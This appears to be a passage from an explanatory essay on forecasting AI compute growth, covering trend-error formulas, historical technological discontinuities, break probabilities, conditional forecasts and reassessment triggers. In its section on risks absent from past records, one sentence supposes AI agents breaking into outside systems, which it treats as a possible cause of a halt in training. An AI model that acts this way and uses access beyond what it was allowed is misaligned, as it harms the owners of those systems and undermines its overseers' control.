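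error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

If the estimate of the drift uses m yearly changes, the average squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so it exceeds the first once the horizon is longer than the record. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

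| Years ahead | 5 years of changes | 10 years of changes | 20 years of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

A short record barely affects the typical error one year ahead, but it makes the error 40% larger ten years ahead. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from a few years of data, the interval needs to be even wider.

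In their main test, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, probably because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they allowed for this, the model matched the errors at almost every horizon. The forecasts had no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

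Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, but the method still gave a 5% chance that a panel would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, a probability that a trend line alone doesn't provide.

If a quantity has grown 5x a year for ten years, with yearly shocks that typically multiply or divide it by 1.5, the central projection is for it to grow 625x over the next four years. The simple formula gives a 90% interval from about 130x to 3,000x. If the squared errors are twice as large, as in the test, the interval widens to about 67x to 5,800x. Even this may be too narrow for AI compute. The faster a technology in the data improved, the noisier its progress was, and extending that relationship to growth of 5x a year would give yearly shocks of a factor of 2 to 3.5. But no technology in the data improved that fast, and the test covered costs, not the size of training runs.

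Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which technologies to exclude. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various data sets made little difference to their basic results, but a test limited to technologies that improved probably still understates the chance that a promising trend will end.

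Their results support using a long record to estimate the slope. As they lengthened the record, m, from 4 to 16 years, the errors fell roughly as they would if growth rates were constant. Clements and Hendry, who worked mostly on economic series, put more weight on adapting quickly. Both approaches start the forecast from the latest value, which protects it after a drop in level. They differ in how fast they revise the slope, and the best speed depends on how often the slope changes compared with how noisy each year is.

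### How often technologies jump ahead

Breaks can also speed progress up. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured jumps by how many years early they came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump stand out.

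The researchers examined 38 trends and found a large, robust jump in 12 of them, or 32%. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% a year per trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind them. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Another was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which carried messages that had previously taken more than a week by ship.

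The 32% is much too high for an ordinary technology because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Four of the ten events also came from three closely related trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Some results depend on the curve a researcher extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early on an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years early on a curve that fitted the earlier warships better.

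The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* used a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged from brief reading that 12 had a big discontinuity and guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The post's yearly rate is also about 0.1%, but this average includes centuries when technology hardly changed. For the technologies that had a discontinuity, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of a newer technology, which implies a rate of roughly 1% a year.

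Neither figure transfers easily to AI, because measuring jumps in years makes large changes in a fast-growing series look small. In a series that grows 5x a year, even a ten-year jump would be a factor of almost 10 million. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret AI project costing $1 trillion when the largest ones cost about $100 million. That project would have been less than four years ahead of the compute trend that OpenAI published in 2018. AI task horizons reached 12 hours about 13 months ahead of METR's projection, which would not count as a jump.

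Changes of slope are more relevant to a medium-term AI forecast. Grace counted a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the selection problem applies here too. If the pattern holds, an unexpected jump is a reason to raise the forecast's growth rate as well as its starting point. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more.

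### A projection with a break in it

A forecaster can also give a break an explicit probability. Suppose that without a break, compute would grow 5x a year for four years, to 625 times its starting level. At the start of each year, there is a 10% chance of a break that permanently halves the logarithmic growth rate, reducing annual growth from 5x to √5, or about 2.2x. For simplicity, assume only one break can happen.

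| Break at the start of | Probability | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 25x |
| Year 2 | 9% | 56x |
| Year 3 | 8.1% | 125x |
| Year 4 | 7.3% | 280x |
| No break | 65.6% | 625x |

The chance of no break is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the median stays at 625x. The ordinary mean falls to about 450x, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, falls to about 300x, less than half the planned growth. A forecaster who publishes only the median would conclude that the risk makes no difference, even though there is a one-in-ten chance that compute grows only 25-fold.

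The next table changes the yearly chance of a break.

| Yearly chance | No break in four years | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 625x | 430x | 530x |
| 10% | 66% | 625x | 300x | 450x |
| 20% | 41% | 280x | 170x | 310x |
| 30% | 24% | 56x | 100x | 220x |

The median doesn't change until the yearly chance of a break passes about 16%, when a break within four years becomes more likely than not. As the yearly chance rises from 20% to 30%, the median falls by a factor of five. The geometric mean changes more smoothly, so it is a better summary when forecasters disagree about the probability.

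The yearly chance of a break is hard to estimate. Growth in training compute has had one lasting slowdown since 2012, from 11.5x a year by OpenAI's estimate to between 4x and 5x. This cut the logarithmic growth rate by about 40%, close to the break in the example, although some of the fall reflects how OpenAI drew its trend line. One slowdown in 14 years suggests a chance of about 7% a year, but with so little data, any rate from well under 1% to about a third is statistically plausible.

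If half of the breaks instead raised growth to 11.2x a year, a change as large on a log scale as the slowdowns, the median and geometric mean would both be 625x, but the mean would be about 1,700x. A utility planning for possible demand from data centres should care about the upward breaks, even if it considers them unlikely.

This calculation leaves out ordinary noise. A forecaster can add it with Farmer and Lafond's formula, but an interval based on past errors already includes any breaks in the record, so adding a break term counts those breaks twice. One way to avoid this is to estimate the noise only from years without a break, then add the break separately.

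### Conditional forecasts and triggers

A single combined probability is of limited use to someone who can influence the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a given policy would make it more or less likely. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason decision-makers underuse forecasts. In their RAND report, they propose that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

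A forecaster might publish three estimates of compute growth over the next four years: 625x if companies keep to their plans, 125x if construction stops for a year, and 25x if the growth rate halves immediately. The forecaster would list the probability of each condition separately, so readers who think a slowdown is more likely can change its probability without changing the growth estimates. Later, an analyst can compare the outcome with the estimate for the condition that occurred, and tell whether an error came from the model or from a wrong guess about whether companies would keep to their plans.

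The RAND report also proposes reassessment triggers, which are observations that should make planners reconsider their assumptions. For example, planners who expect slow progress should do so if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and his co-authors add that a yearly review would be too slow if powerful systems might arrive in the late 2020s.

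The three triggers below apply the idea to compute and capability. They use trends from earlier sections, and the thresholds are suggestions.

| Trigger | Change to the forecast | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold over four quarters have less than twice the capacity of those sold in the previous four | Lower the growth rate of compute | A new chip model arrives late |
| The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 7 points below its trend | Lower the growth rate of capability | Companies are holding back finished models |
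| Outside assessors find that capability at a second company has risen at least twice as fast as before October 2025 for six months | Raise the growth rate of capability and tie it less closely to compute | The company is catching up with a competitor |

Chip capacity sold has recently grown about 2.5x a year, and halving that rate in logarithms would give 1.6x. The 2x threshold lies between the two, so a result below it is closer to the slower path. A halt of a few months could also produce a result below 2x, so the forecaster should check whether growth has recovered a year later before treating the slowdown as permanent.

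A threshold of 7 points on the capabilities index equals six months of progress at the current trend. A smaller threshold would often give false alarms, because the trend keeps rising between record-setting releases while the record score stays flat. But the 7-point threshold responds slowly, so if progress fell to half its old rate, the record would take about a year to fall 7 points behind the trend.

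The third trigger relies on access that few outsiders have. If those who have it found the same doubling at another company as METR estimated at Anthropic, an explanation specific to Anthropic would become less likely.

Forecasters who expect the old trend to return can explain away a bad result, but this is harder if they wrote the thresholds down in advance. Yet Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without a dramatic change in policy, and people argue about what a threshold means once a system has reached it. The warning applies more to policy than to forecasting, because a government that restricts AI development over a false alarm may do lasting harm, whereas a forecaster can reverse a mistaken revision at the next update.

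### When to trust the plain trend

There is a good case for leaving a trend alone, because a long record already includes many accidents, shortages and policy changes, and its growth rate reflects their effects. Training compute kept growing 4x to 5x a year through a pandemic and American export controls. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear structural breaks, but they similarly argue that these were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts.

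Forecasters who list individual risks can easily exaggerate the total. Suppose someone lists six threats to AI compute, such as a war, a credit squeeze and a new law, and gives each a 5% chance per year of causing a lasting slowdown. If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one such slowdown is 26% a year. That would mean about four slowdowns over 14 years, but the compute trend has had one. Some of the threats probably existed all along, so the past growth rate already reflects them. Others overlap, so counting them separately can count the same loss twice. For example, a data centre with no power connection may also fail to get a loan.

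Companies may also find a substitute for whatever has become scarce, as chipmakers did when clock speeds stalled. A forecaster who subtracts the full effect of each risk will miss that response.

Aggregates absorb shocks only if the shocks are at least partly independent. Suppose ten equal builders each have a 90% chance of growing 5x in a year and a 10% chance of not growing at all. If their troubles are unrelated, total growth will almost always be close to 4.6x. If they all depend on one lender, which has a 10% chance of withdrawing, the average is still 4.6x, but there is a 10% chance that the total doesn't grow. A few companies do most of the spending on AI data centres, and many of the others depend on the same lenders and customers, so AI compute has some of this shared risk.

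A past trend also doesn't account for dangers that were absent from its record. Before 2026, no leading AI company had stopped training frontier models because its agents had broken into outside systems. The industry also hasn't been through a long period of expensive credit at anywhere near its present size. A forecaster has to estimate such risks separately, even though the estimates will be imprecise.

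Limits that follow from arithmetic belong in the central projection rather than among the possible shocks. For example, chip supply will eventually slow the growth of the largest training runs. If a forecaster entered that slowdown as a 10% risk, the projection would be too high in most of the cases where no shock happens.

Allowing for a break also matters more over longer horizons. With a 10% yearly chance of the break described above, the geometric mean for next year falls only from 5x to 4.6x, well within ordinary noise, but after four years it is less than half the plan. A plain trend with a realistic uncertainty interval is enough for most one-year forecasts of compute, especially when the data centres are already under construction. For 2030, the forecaster needs a break term and a growth rate that declines towards that of chip supply.
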